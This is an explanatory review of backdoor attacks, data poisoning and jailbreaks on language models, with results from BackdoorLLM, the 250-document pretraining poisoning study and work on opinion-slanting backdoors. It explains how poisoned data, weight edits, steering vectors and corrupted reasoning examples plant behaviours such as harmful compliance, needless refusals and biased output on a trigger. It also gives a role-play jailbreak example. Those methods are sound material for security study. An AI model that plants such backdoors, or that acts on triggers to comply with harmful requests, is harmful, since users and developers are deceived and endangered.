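# Backdoors and jailbreaks in language models, compared with data poisoning of image generators

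## Training, prompts and the three kinds of attack

A large language model is a neural network that continues text, one fragment at a time. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request its safety training taught it to refuse, without changing the model. Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. It is one way to plant a backdoor, and tools such as Nightshade also use it to disrupt image generators, which learn from pictures gathered on the web. All three belong to adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data.

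### From web text to a finished model

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens x₁ to xₙ, the network assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the weights to give the actual next token a higher probability, by lowering the average of −log p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ) over the training text. To write, the system picks a likely token, appends it and runs the network again. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (Xu and Parhi, 2025) describes this loop. Nothing in this procedure separates honest text from text that somebody wrote to influence the model.

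The first and by far the largest stage is pretraining. Most companies say little about theirs, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The larger model, with 32 billion weights, was pretrained on about 5.5 trillion tokens of text. Pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, made up 76.1% of the mix. The team started from 252.6 billion web documents and kept 9.7 billion after removing spam, adult sites, documents of unusual length, text in other languages and many duplicates. These filters mostly test for quality, so a well-written page with a hostile purpose would probably pass them. A shorter stage on 100 billion tokens, which the team calls midtraining, then added more mathematics and code and some early examples of instructions.

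An outsider can tamper with training data simply by publishing material online. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so anyone who buys a listed domain can also change what later downloaders receive (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which describes this weakness, is the current edition of AI 100-2, the standard taxonomy of attacks maintained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

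A pretrained model continues text, and instruction tuning gets it most of the way to answering questions. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model further on these pairs. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark built on the same family of models, notes that this supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token objective of pretraining. Outside contractors often write the pairs, and an attacker could be among them. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) raise that possibility in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, but add that researchers have studied its feasibility less than that of web poisoning.

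Developers then train the model on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the classic method, people compare pairs of responses, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains directly on the chosen and rejected responses. Many developers add a round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where a fixed rule supplies the reward. An attacker who supplies some of the preference comparisons can influence what the model learns to treat as a good answer.

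Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, mostly takes place in these later stages, which are short. Ettinger and colleagues spent about 47 days training the Olmo 3 base model and about 9 on everything after it. The order of the steps also varies. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) trained *Apertus 1.5*, a Swiss open model from October 2026, with reinforcement learning before preference training, while Olmo 3 used the reverse order. They also started from the finished weights of their own earlier release. Many developers start from someone else's weights, and anything an attacker has hidden in them may carry over into the new model.

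The last stage is use. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can edit them or train them further. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, an outsider can only send prompts and read replies, which is enough for a jailbreak. Third parties can also attack a model that reads web pages or documents, because the model receives data and instructions through the same channel and may follow a command in a page it was only asked to summarise. Vassilev and colleagues class this kind of attack separately, as indirect prompt injection.

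### Images and captions

Diffusion text-to-image generators learn from pictures with captions. At each training step, software adds a random amount of noise to a picture, and the network estimates that noise from the noisy picture and an encoding of the caption. Training lowers the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t, c)‖², where xₜ is the picture at noise level t, c is the caption, ε is the noise and ε_θ is the network's estimate. The caption makes the noise easier to estimate because a caption that mentions a dog, for example, narrows down what a grey blur could be, so the network learns to link words with visual features. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise step by step, with the user's prompt in place of the caption. Much of what the prompt "dog" produces therefore depends on the training pictures whose captions mention dogs. Someone who can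 alter enough of those pictures or their captions can change what the word produces without direct access to the generator.

### One behaviour, several attacks

A harmless example makes the three definitions easier to keep apart. Souly and colleagues used data poisoning to give a language model a backdoor that switches it from English to German. They resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from the halfway point and mixed in poisoned text. Afterwards the model switched to German when the trigger appeared and otherwise stayed in English.

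Someone with access to the weights could create the same backdoor without poisoning any documents. They could edit the weights directly, or change the training procedure so that it rewards German after the trigger, and then offer the model for download. NIST's taxonomy calls this model poisoning. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from data poisoning by whether the victim receives a poisoned model or poisoned data. A developer who inspects every training document will still miss a backdoor that came with the starting weights.

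Poisoning can also do its work without a trigger. Suppose the attacker fills the training set with English questions about railways and German answers. The finished model may then reply in German to anyone who asks about trains, and the attacker adds nothing to the question. Fendley and colleagues describe such cases as having an "identity trigger", a trigger function that leaves the input as it is. The idea is older than language models. In 2008 researchers poisoned a spam filter with junk messages full of words from ordinary mail, and the filter began to block legitimate messages. (The railway case sits close to the border, because a topic can also serve as a trigger. What decides it is whether the attacker means to switch the behaviour on, or just wants the model to be wrong about trains.)

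A prompt is a jailbreak only if it gets the model to break a rule its developers set. Suppose they trained the model to refuse every request to reply in a language other than English. A user who gets it to reply in German anyway, by having it role-play a Berlin tour guide, has jailbroken it. If the developers had no objection to German, asking for a German reply would be ordinary use. The jailbreak doesn't change the weights, so the model will still refuse a plain request for German in a new conversation.

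The categories also overlap when a backdoor is planted to make the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Vassilev and colleagues note that the trigger then acts as a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different requests.

The literature draws these distinctions more loosely. Xu and Parhi treat backdoors as a special type of data poisoning, which leaves no obvious place for backdoors made by editing weights, although their survey also covers attacks on weights. Fendley and colleagues use "poisoning" for any attack on training. Some papers say "Trojan" where most say "backdoor". One is *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a research programme that IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, started in 2019. The programme also found "natural Trojans", which are shortcuts that a model learns from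 ordinary data, such as always associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit them much like a planted trigger. They fall outside the definition of a backdoor used here because nobody planted them, but a tool that searches a model for triggers may well find them.

### BadNets and the first neural backdoors

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg brought the idea of a backdoor to neural networks in *BadNets* (2017), which examines the risks of paying someone else to train a network. In its scenario, the customer specifies the network's design, receives the trained weights and accepts them if the network does well on test images that the trainer has never seen. To add a backdoor, the trainer must therefore hide a second function in the network without changing its design or reducing its ordinary accuracy.

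Gu and colleagues showed that poisoned training images alone can plant a backdoor in an image classifier. On handwritten digits, they used a small mark in the corner of the image as the trigger and tested all 90 ways of mislabeling one digit as another. The error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without poisoned images, while more than 99.9% of marked digits received the attacker's label. In a test on traffic signs, a sticker on a stop sign made the network classify it as a speed-limit sign more than 90% of the time. The backdoor weakened but survived when the researchers retrained the network on Swedish signs. The retrained network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly, but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. The same trigger lowered the accuracy of a comparable network without the backdoor by only 2.5 points.

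The customer's acceptance test could not have caught any of this because it contained no triggers. Language models present the same problem, and they have far more possible inputs.

### What the attacker can touch, know and want

A claim that an attack works means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, wants and can access or change. NIST's 2025 edition sorts attacks by these three things and by the stage of a system's life cycle at which they happen. It treats systems that generate content separately from systems that classify or predict.

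Vassilev and colleagues list four kinds of access that an attacker may have to a generative system: control of part of the training data, control of the model's weights, control of outside resources that the model reads while in use, and the ability to send queries. A typical jailbreak needs only the ability to send queries. A backdoor usually needs access during training to plant the behaviour and again during use to present the trigger, though an unsuspecting user may also supply the trigger by accident. Poisoning an image generator needs access only to the training data, because ordinary users bring out the effect with ordinary prompts.

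An attacker may know everything about the system (a white-box attack), little beyond its inputs and outputs (a black-box attack), or any amount in between. White-box results show how a defence holds up against the worst case, though they can seem artificial. Detailed knowledge of many models is also freely available because their weights are published.

The taxonomy separates four aims an attacker may have, which are to make the system unavailable or useless, to make it produce wrong outputs of the attacker's choosing, to extract private information, or to get past restrictions on its use. The German model illustrates three of them. If it answers everyone in German, English speakers have lost the service. If it switches to German only on a trigger, the attacker controls when its output is wrong. The user with the tour guide has got past a restriction. One technique can serve several aims,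 so data poisoning and backdoors each appear in more than one branch of the taxonomy.

Whether two results can be compared also depends on their threat models. Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls the entire training process, while Souly and colleagues assumed one who can change only a fixed number of training examples and has no control over how the developer trains the model. A successful attack under the second set of assumptions is more worrying because many more people could attempt it.

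### Counting successes

The usual measure of all these attacks is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model shows the behaviour the attacker wanted. Fendley and colleagues write it as an average. Take N test inputs that carry the trigger, let M(xᵢ) be the model's output on the i-th, and let F be a function that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure:

ASR = (1/N) · Σ F(M(xᵢ))

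(Their version also gives F the correct answer as an input, which matters when any wrong label counts as success.) For the German model, F returns 1 if the output switches to German. Other behaviours are harder to score. F can take values between 0 and 1 when success is a matter of degree, as with an insulting tone. For jailbreaks, somebody has to decide what counts as compliance.

The attack success rate can mislead by itself. If a model switches to German on 90 of 100 prompts with the trigger, but also on 85 of the same prompts without it, the trigger accounts for very little and the model is just bad at staying in English. Souly and colleagues therefore report two more figures. Clean accuracy is the share of outputs without the trigger that stay in English. Near-trigger accuracy is the same share for inputs with a similar-looking but different trigger, which tests how precise the backdoor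 is. Their language-switching models reached almost perfect attack success with no loss in either accuracy. In a separate experiment, where the planted behaviour was gibberish, they compared how improbable the text was, token by token, with and without the trigger, and counted only a large gap as success.

A second baseline, less common but just as useful, is the performance of a clean model, one without the backdoor, on inputs that contain the trigger. In one of Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign tests, the sticker lowered the clean network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, presumably because it made the signs harder to read. The backdoored network's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 1.3%, so the backdoor clearly caused most of the drop, but some of it would have happened anyway. Similarly, in the German case, many clean models would reply in German if the trigger were itself a German phrase.

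For a jailbreak, the matching control is the same request without the tactic. If a model already complies with 30% of a set of harmful requests when asked plainly, and a role-play prompt raises that to 40%, the tactic has added ten percentage points. Reporting only the 40% would wrongly attribute existing failures of the safety training to the tactic.

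## How a backdoor gets into a language model

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024; presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025) is a benchmark for comparing backdoor attacks. It groups them by four routes into the model: poisoned training data, edited weights, manipulated hidden states and hijacked chains of reasoning. It covers eight attacks, seven target behaviours and six main models in more than 200 experiments. Five of the attacks use poisoned data and each of the other routes has only one, so a poor result for one of those routes may reflect the particular attack rather than the route.

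### Poisoned data

To poison a model during fine-tuning, the attacker prepares pairs of prompts and responses. Most of them can be ordinary. In the rest, the attacker adds the trigger to the prompt and replaces the response with the one they want. Li and colleagues write the training objective as

θ* = arg min_θ E[ L_clean(f_θ(x_c), y_c) + λ · L_BD(f_θ(x_b), y_b) ]

where θ stands for the weights and f_θ for the model that has those weights. The clean pair (x_c, y_c) is a prompt with its proper response, and the poisoned pair (x_b, y_b) is a prompt containing the trigger with the attacker's response. L_clean is large when the model gives the proper response a low probability, and L_BD is large when it gives the attacker's response a low probability. E averages over the training examples, λ sets how much the backdoor counts compared with ordinary behaviour, and θ* is the set of weights with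 the lowest total.

Both terms are versions of the next-token loss from pretraining. But as Wang, Zhang and colleagues explain in *ConfGuard* (2025), both terms count only the response tokens, so the model learns to react to the trigger without learning to write it.

Suppose a clean pair has a question with an English answer, and a poisoned pair has the same question plus the trigger with a German answer. A model that ignores the trigger will do badly on one of the two, so training can lower the loss on both only by making the answer's language depend on the trigger. The clean pairs also keep the backdoor hidden, because a model trained only on poisoned pairs might answer everything in German.

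An attacker who only supplies data can't set λ. But if the developer weights all examples equally and a share p of them is poisoned, the average loss is (1 − p) · L_clean + p · L_BD. This is the same objective with λ = p/(1 − p), so one poisoned example in a hundred gives a λ of about 0.01. That sounds too small to matter. However, the clean examples contain no triggers, so little in the clean term opposes the backdoor, and even a faint push towards it can add up over training. (How many examples it takes is the subject of the next section.)

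In principle, this route requires only access to the training set. In the benchmark, though, Li and colleagues also ran the training themselves, using LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. They consider the threat practical because an attacker can fine-tune a model privately and then upload it to Hugging Face, a public repository where other developers download models. Their results are better evidence for that scenario than for an attack through a few web pages, where the attacker can't choose the rest of the data or test the model before its release.

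A developer who trains the model further may weaken a backdoor without knowing it is there. Fendley and colleagues reviewed 65 papers and found that extra clean examples removed some backdoors but left many others working. To avoid suspicion, an attacker can use a "clean-label" attack, in which every poisoned example keeps a response that a human reviewer would accept as correct. This makes the poisoned data harder to filter, but in one of the reviewed studies the attack needed about ten times as much of it.

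### Edited weights

The benchmark's example of this route is BadEdit, which builds on the idea that parts of a language model work like a lookup table, where an internal pattern (the key) retrieves associated content (the value). BadEdit changes a few of these associations so that the pattern the trigger produces retrieves the attacker's output. The attacker needs the model's weights, access to its internal activity and only about 15 examples, and then has to get someone to use the edited model.

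The editing method worked very well on GPT-2, a model from 2019. In a test where the model labels sentences as positive or negative, the edited GPT-2 gave the attacker's label to 99.5% of inputs with the trigger and 58.9% of those without. The method had much less effect on Llama-3-8B, which gave the attacker's label to 60.7% of inputs with the trigger and 48.1% without. On another task, the trigger lowered the attack's success rate on Llama-2-7B from 45.5% to 40.5%.

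Li and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy. A larger model has more weights that do similar work, so changing a few associations has less effect. This is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it, because the Llama models are also newer than GPT-2 and were trained to follow instructions. They also take the high success rates without the trigger as a sign that the attack is easy to notice. But in a two-label task, a model that answers correctly will give the attacker's label about half the time, because that label is often the right one.

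Editing weights by hand takes some expertise, but Wang, Lu and Li found in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) that general-purpose AI models can make such edits, at least in small classifiers.

The benchmark's definition of this route includes changes to the network's architecture, but Reese and colleagues treat those as a separate category, alongside data and weights. An architecture backdoor sits in a component such as the function that determines how strongly a neuron responds, so someone who checks only the weights could miss it.

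### Hidden states and chains of reasoning

The benchmark's attacks for the other two routes act while the model is running and do not change its stored weights, so it is debatable whether they are backdoors.

A hidden state is the list of numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. The benchmark's attack on hidden states, the Trojan Activation Attack, compares the states for a normal response with those for an unwanted response written by a model without safety training. The difference between them is a "steering vector". Adding it to the hidden state during use pushes the output towards the unwanted behaviour. The attacker therefore has to control the software that runs the model, or supply a version of the model with the vector built in.

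On Llama-2-7B, the vector raised the share of toxic responses from 17% to 83%. Harmful compliance was harder to produce. When Llama-2-13B wrote its own answers, it complied with 28% of harmful requests without the vector and 25% with it. When it chose between two prepared answers, the vector raised the rate from 25% to 98%. Li and colleagues conclude that the attack fails on more capable models. This is true only of the written answers, but they are the better test because choosing a harmful answer from a pair is far easier than writing one.

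The benchmark's test for biased statements is less useful. It counted more than 95% of the written answers of three unmodified Llama models as biased, so an attack could barely raise the rate. The attacker also has to find a suitable strength for the vector by trial and error for each model and task, and setting it too high ruins the text. Li and colleagues consider the amount of computation this search needs to be a practical limit on the attack.

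The attack on reasoning doesn't require access to the model's weights or training data. Models often do better at mathematics when they write out intermediate steps, and a prompt can encourage this by including a few worked examples. In BadChain, the attacker gives some of these examples an extra step that changes a correct result into a wrong one. If the user's question contains the trigger, the model may copy the extra step into its own reasoning. Reese and colleagues point out that this works even on models that outsiders can reach only through a company's servers. The attacker still needs to control part of the prompt, for example by writing a template that other people reuse.

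On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-2-7B copied the extra step in 82.5% of its answers but reached the attacker's intended wrong answer in only 8.6%, because it got the arithmetic wrong. Llama-3-70B copied the step in 99.2% of its answers and reached the attacker's answer in 84.4%. Its accuracy also fell from 88.5% to 0.9%. If that figure comes from questions without the trigger, as the label "clean accuracy" suggests, the attack was not hidden. All the worked examples for this task contained the extra step, so the model had no example of normal behaviour to follow.

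### Triggers

The simplest trigger is a rare or invented word. Such a word seldom appears by accident, so the backdoor is rarely activated in ordinary use, but it looks out of place to readers, and software that checks fluency can detect it. Some attacks use several words. The backdoor may activate when any one of them appears, which gives the attacker more ways to trigger it, or only when all of them appear together, which makes accidental activation even less likely.

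A topic can also be a trigger. Fendley and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which the attackers rewrote reviews to mention Asian food or a waitress, and trained a classifier to associate these topics, however they were worded, with a particular label.

Style and grammar can also act as triggers. In their *ConfGuard* experiments, Wang and colleagues planted backdoors that reacted to text in the style of the Bible, Shakespeare or poetry, and another that reacted to a particular sentence structure. A list of forbidden words would catch none of these. A trigger can also be the situation a prompt describes. Some of the models in Fendley and colleagues' review behaved differently when the prompt gave a date after a certain year. Others reacted to headlines about events later than their training data, without being told the date, although further training on clean examples removed that backdoor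 completely.

The benchmark includes attacks originally designed around topics and dates, but it used fixed phrases for both. The "topic" phrase appeared before requests unrelated to the topic, and the "date" phrase gave a year. The results for these attacks therefore show how models react to a repeated phrase, and are weak evidence about a model that has to recognise what a conversation is about or work out when it is taking place.

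Wang and colleagues sort backdoors by who supplies the trigger. If the trigger is an odd word, the attacker nearly always supplies it, usually to embarrass the company that runs the model or to misuse a system built on it. If the trigger is a common name or topic, an ordinary user who doesn't know the backdoor exists can supply it, and the attacker's aim is to mislead that user.

### Behaviours

The benchmark tests four behaviours most fully: wrong labels, a slanted tone, needless refusals and compliance with harmful requests. It also includes toxic text, biased statements and faulty mathematics.

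A wrong label is the traditional target, dating from when most backdoor research concerned classifiers, and it is the easiest to score. A needless refusal makes the model useless whenever the trigger appears, and it is easy to teach because the attacker can use the same sentence every time. A slanted tone has no fixed wording, so a person or another model must judge whether it is there. Harmful compliance is also open-ended, and to teach it the attacker has to overcome the model's safety training.

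### The review by Fendley and colleagues

Fendley and colleagues divide the field differently because they define poisoning as an attack on training. Their review therefore excludes attacks on already trained models, such as steering vectors, manipulated worked examples and direct edits to the weights. Of the benchmark's four routes, only poisoned data is clearly within their scope.

Within that scope they distinguish attacks more finely, by poison set (the examples the attacker chooses to alter), trigger, behaviour and deployment. The poison set might be every question about politics, and the trigger a word that the attacker adds to those questions. Because they treat the poison set and the trigger separately, they can also describe attacks without an added trigger, such as the model that always answers questions about trains in German, which has no obvious place in the benchmark.

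They also distinguish "concrete" from "meta" versions of the poison set, the trigger and the behaviour. A concrete trigger is a fixed operation on the text, such as inserting a given word. A meta trigger is any text with a given property, such as a biblical style, as tested by a function φ. A concrete behaviour might be a fixed sentence in the output, while a meta behaviour might be any insult. Of the 65 papers, 27 used concepts of this kind somewhere in the attack.

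"Deployment" distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning. When an attacker fine-tunes a model on poisoned examples and uploads the result, Li and colleagues call it data poisoning, but under this distinction it is model poisoning. "Model poisoning" is probably the more useful label for a developer deciding what to inspect.

The benchmark's scheme usefully covers attacks that involve no training. But it sorts mostly by technique, and technique alone doesn't determine how well a backdoor is hidden or who will trigger it.

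### Results for poisoned data

The benchmark's main comparison tests five kinds of data poisoning on four models, with similar training settings. The table gives the success rates for Llama-2-13B-Chat, in per cent. The poisoned model's figures are averages over the five attacks.

| Behaviour | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, with trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, with trigger |
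|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 54.3 | 56.7 | 58.4 | 97.5 |
| Slanted tone | 0.1 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 57.2 |
| Needless refusal | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 90.1 |
| Harmful compliance | 10.5 | 15.8 | 10.3 | 89.8 |

Harmful compliance is the most worrying result. The poisoned model complied with about 90% of harmful requests with the trigger and about 10% without it. The clean model also complied with about 10%, so an ordinary safety test would have found nothing unusual. The needless refusals were almost as well hidden. The 97.5% rate for wrong labels overstates the effect, because the model already gave the attacker's label more than half the time, often correctly.

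Slanted tone had the lowest average and the widest spread, from 13% to 89% depending on the attack. The phrase that gives a year did worst. In the same model, that phrase produced refusals 93% of the time and harmful compliance 93% of the time, so it can evidently work as a trigger. This counts against Li and colleagues' speculation that a number is not distinctive enough to be one. The difficulty must lie in the slanted tone, or in its combination with the phrase.

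Poisoning raised the smaller Llama-2-7B's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 21% to about a third even when the trigger was absent. The larger model did not show this side effect. Fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's safety training, which may have happened here. A buyer who compared the poisoned model with the original could have noticed that something was wrong but could not have identified the problem.

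Mistral-7B shows why a poisoned model should be compared with the clean one. Before poisoning, it complied with 84% of harmful requests without a trigger and 83% of those with one. Afterwards, it complied with 58% of requests without the trigger and 89% of those with it. The trigger therefore made a difference of 31 percentage points in the poisoned model, but poisoning had raised compliance with triggered requests by only about six points. Most of the gap arose because the model refused more requests without the trigger. The clean part of the training data is the likely reason. In the set-up that Li and colleagues describe for Llama-2-7B, it paired harmful requests with refusals, which amounts to a little extra safety training.

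(The six points may also be partly noise. The benchmark sets aside about 120 harmful requests for testing, and with that many, a success rate of 85% has a standard error of roughly three points.)

The paper concludes that backdoors can greatly increase harmful compliance even in models with good safety training. The results for Llama-2-13B strongly support this. The results for Mistral-7B provide little evidence because that model had little resistance to harmful requests even before the backdoor was added.

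The behaviour also affects how hard a backdoor is to remove. On Llama-2-7B, the best of the defences that Li and colleagues tried reduced needless refusals from an average of 84% to 0.1%. This defence, CleanGen, compares the model's output with that of a second model and replaces suspicious tokens. Another defence, CROW, reduced the refusals to about 5% by retraining the model so that its internal activity changes more smoothly from layer to layer. For harmful compliance, CleanGen still left a success rate of 42%, and CROW and four other methods left it between 83% and 86%. The main results put the undefended rate at 84%, so those five did essentially nothing. (The undefended rates printed beside the defences are higher, but they repeat the figures for wrong labels and are presumably a mistake.)

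Li and colleagues suggest that a fixed refusal is easier to suppress because it links the trigger to one output. Harmful responses vary with the request, so a defence has no single pattern to detect. The researchers also warn that defences based on further training may weaken the model's safety training, which would help the attacker.

### Model size

Reese and colleagues summarise the benchmark as indicating that larger models may be more vulnerable to certain backdoors. The benchmark's current text supports this only for hijacked reasoning, and suggests the opposite for edited weights. With poisoned data, model size made little difference to harmful compliance. Three attacks succeeded 81% to 86% of the time on Llama-2-70B, and 82% to 88% on Llama-2-7B.

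Even when an attack hijacks a model's reasoning, larger models aren't consistently more vulnerable. Li and colleagues report a clear relation between size and vulnerability, particularly on GSM8K. But Llama-2-70B copied the attacker's step more often than Llama-2-7B on only three of the six sets of reasoning problems, and less often on the other three. The relation is stronger in the Llama 3 family, where the larger model was more vulnerable on five of the six. Following a worked example takes some skill, so it makes sense that better models would follow a corrupted one more faithfully, but these results don't justify a general rule.

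These models are old and small by current standards. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and Llama 3 from 2024, and the largest versions tested have 70 billion weights. The benchmark shows that the routes work and how their effects differ, but its percentages are poor predictions for a system released in 2026, which will have had much more safety training.

### Backdoors that slant opinions

The benchmark's version of a slanted tone was crude. In the examples that Li and colleagues print, the poisoned model insults the user. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) studies a subtler and perhaps more realistic threat, in which a company or political group builds a model that speaks well or badly of a chosen subject. Because the attacker is the model's builder, they can poison as much of the training data as they like and don't need to hide it.

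Das and colleagues ran over 1,000 evaluations, mainly on Llama-2-7B. They tried to slant its responses about abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI, and compared backdoors triggered by particular words with backdoors triggered by the topic. Another model, GPT-5-nano, scored each response for negativity on a scale from 0 to 1. The clean model scored 0.13.

Attempts to make the model more positive barely worked. The best result was 0.10, and some attempts made it more negative. Negative slants were easier to plant, with averages between 0.17 and 0.22 for word-triggered attacks and between 0.21 and 0.48 for topic-triggered ones. Das and colleagues conclude that topic triggers are generally better for negative slants. However, the highest averages, 0.37 and 0.48, came from an attack that used training responses written by GPT-4, while the others used responses from Llama-2-7B itself. Without that attack,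 the topic triggers averaged at most 0.29, so their advantage may come as much from the quality of the training responses as from the trigger.

The scores are harder to interpret for two more reasons. First, the highest score, 0.61, came from a model that had lost much of its general ability. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had dropped from 46% to 21%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Second, the negativity scores covered only responses about the chosen topics. When all the training examples are poisoned, as in some of the runs, no example teaches the model to stay neutral on other topics. A model that had become hostile about everything would have scored as well as one that was hostile only about the chosen topics.

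One reason for the difference between positive and negative slants is simply that the clean model was already quite positive, so there was little left to gain. Das and colleagues add another, based on perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

Here x is the prompt, the yₜ are the n tokens of the response, and a lower value means that the text is more likely under the model. For Biden, the positive training responses had an average perplexity of 7.24 and the negative ones 5.39. The other two topics showed smaller gaps in the same direction. Training therefore had to change the model more to make the positive responses likely. It is a little strange that the negative responses were more predictable, since the model rarely writes them. Perhaps the negative training texts were more formulaic, in which case their lower perplexity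 would reflect their style rather than their opinion.

Das and colleagues also tested CROW and CleanGen. CROW left some of the negative slants in place and substantially lowered the model's exam scores. After positive attacks, it sometimes left the model more negative than it had been originally. CleanGen removed more of the slant and preserved the model's abilities, but it runs a second model alongside the first, which roughly doubles the computation. The second model must also be free of the same backdoor, so a user who distrusts the builder would have to get it from somebody else.

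## How much poisoned text a backdoor needs

Researchers studying poisoned pretraining data at first mostly assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of it. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used 0.1% in 2024. If so, large models are fairly safe, because developers train them on more text and the attacker must supply proportionally more poison. Under a rule of thumb called Chinchilla scaling, a model should get about 20 tokens of training text per weight, so one with 600 million weights gets 12 billion tokens and one with 13 billion weights gets 260 billion. The attacker's 0.1% rises from 12 million tokens to 260 million, which is a lot of text to slip into a dataset unnoticed.

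The assumption is about the poison rate, which is the share of training data that is poisoned. Souly and colleagues tested it by keeping the number of poisoned examples (the poison count) fixed while increasing the amount of clean data.

### 250 documents

The researchers pretrained 72 models from scratch. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, called this the largest study of data poisoning to date. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The researchers trained each size on the amount of text that Chinchilla scaling recommends, and the two smaller sizes also on half and twice that amount, for eight combinations of model and dataset. They tested each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random through the training text, and ran each setup three times with different random seeds.

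The backdoor made the model write gibberish when it saw the trigger. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining. Researchers can measure a backdoor for harmful compliance only after safety training, because a model that has never learned to refuse will continue a harmful text with or without a trigger.

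To test a model, the researchers gave it the openings of 300 documents it had not seen, once with the trigger and once without, and compared the perplexity of its output. After reading samples, they judged that a rise of more than 50 meant noticeably broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, and 500 documents also worked. The attack failed with 100 documents, so the threshold for this behaviour lies between 100 and 250.

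The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model the poison rate was:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data. Their share of the largest model's data was more than twenty times smaller, and the attack worked about as well. At the 0.1% rate from older research, an attacker would have needed roughly 155,000 documents of this length to poison the largest model.

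One possible explanation is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could cancel out the dilution. The runs with half and twice the usual text help separate these two effects, because they changed the amount of clean data while the model stayed the same size. This fourfold difference in clean data had little effect on the backdoor. Models of different sizes also acquired the backdoor at similar points in training, after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents.

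### Other behaviours and fine-tuning

The backdoor that switches Pythia from English to German also had similar success rates across runs after training on the same number of poisoned examples, even though poison rates ranged from 0.1% to 5%. Souly and colleagues also poisoned the model at three points in its original training: about a quarter of the way through, halfway, and almost at the end. With the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) held constant, the amount of clean text the model had already trained on made no difference.

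The model needed more poisoned examples in total when they filled a large part of a batch, the group of examples that training processes before each adjustment of the weights. This may be because the model needs a certain number of adjustments to learn the behaviour. In the test at three points of training, the batches contained only poison, and the backdoor became strong after about four of them, or around 4,000 examples at 1,024 per batch. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one behaviour and one way of spreading the poison.

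During fine-tuning, the researchers planted a more harmful backdoor, which made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. They varied the dataset's size from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the number of poisoned examples again predicted success far better than their share of the data. They found a similar result for GPT-3.5 Turbo using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. In that model, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a language-switching backdoor to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest.

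They summarised the GPT-3.5 Turbo results in a formula:

ASR ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^k)

Here n is the size of the dataset and k is the number of poisoned examples. Without poison, the exponent is 1 and the success rate is close to zero. Each poisoned example shrinks the exponent by a tenth, which raises the success rate towards 1. By this formula, making the dataset a hundred times larger raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success by only about five. The formula is only a loose summary, because the printed constants give lower numbers than the experiments needed, and Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit about as well.

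The learning rate mattered more than the amount of clean data. In the same model, with 1,000 training examples, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success ranged from 20 at the highest learning rate tested to 90 at the lowest. An outside attacker doesn't know the learning rate, so even with a reliable rule about counts, they would have to guess how many poisoned examples to use.

### What happens after the poison

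Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. In Pythia, the success rate fell slowly over at least 1,700 additional steps of clean pretraining. How fast it fell depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison, but they had too few runs to say why. In Llama, when all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, enough clean examples afterwards brought the success rate to nearly zero. The effect of a given number of poisoned examples can therefore depend on when they appear in training.

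Souly and colleagues also imitated safety training by teaching the models to answer German questions in English. A hundred such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and the same kind of training nearly removed the backdoor from Pythia. This test favours the defender because it trains directly against the planted behaviour. Real safety training also works directly against harmful compliance, but a developer has no particular reason to train against an unexpected switch of language. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown an attack that survives realistic training from start to finish.

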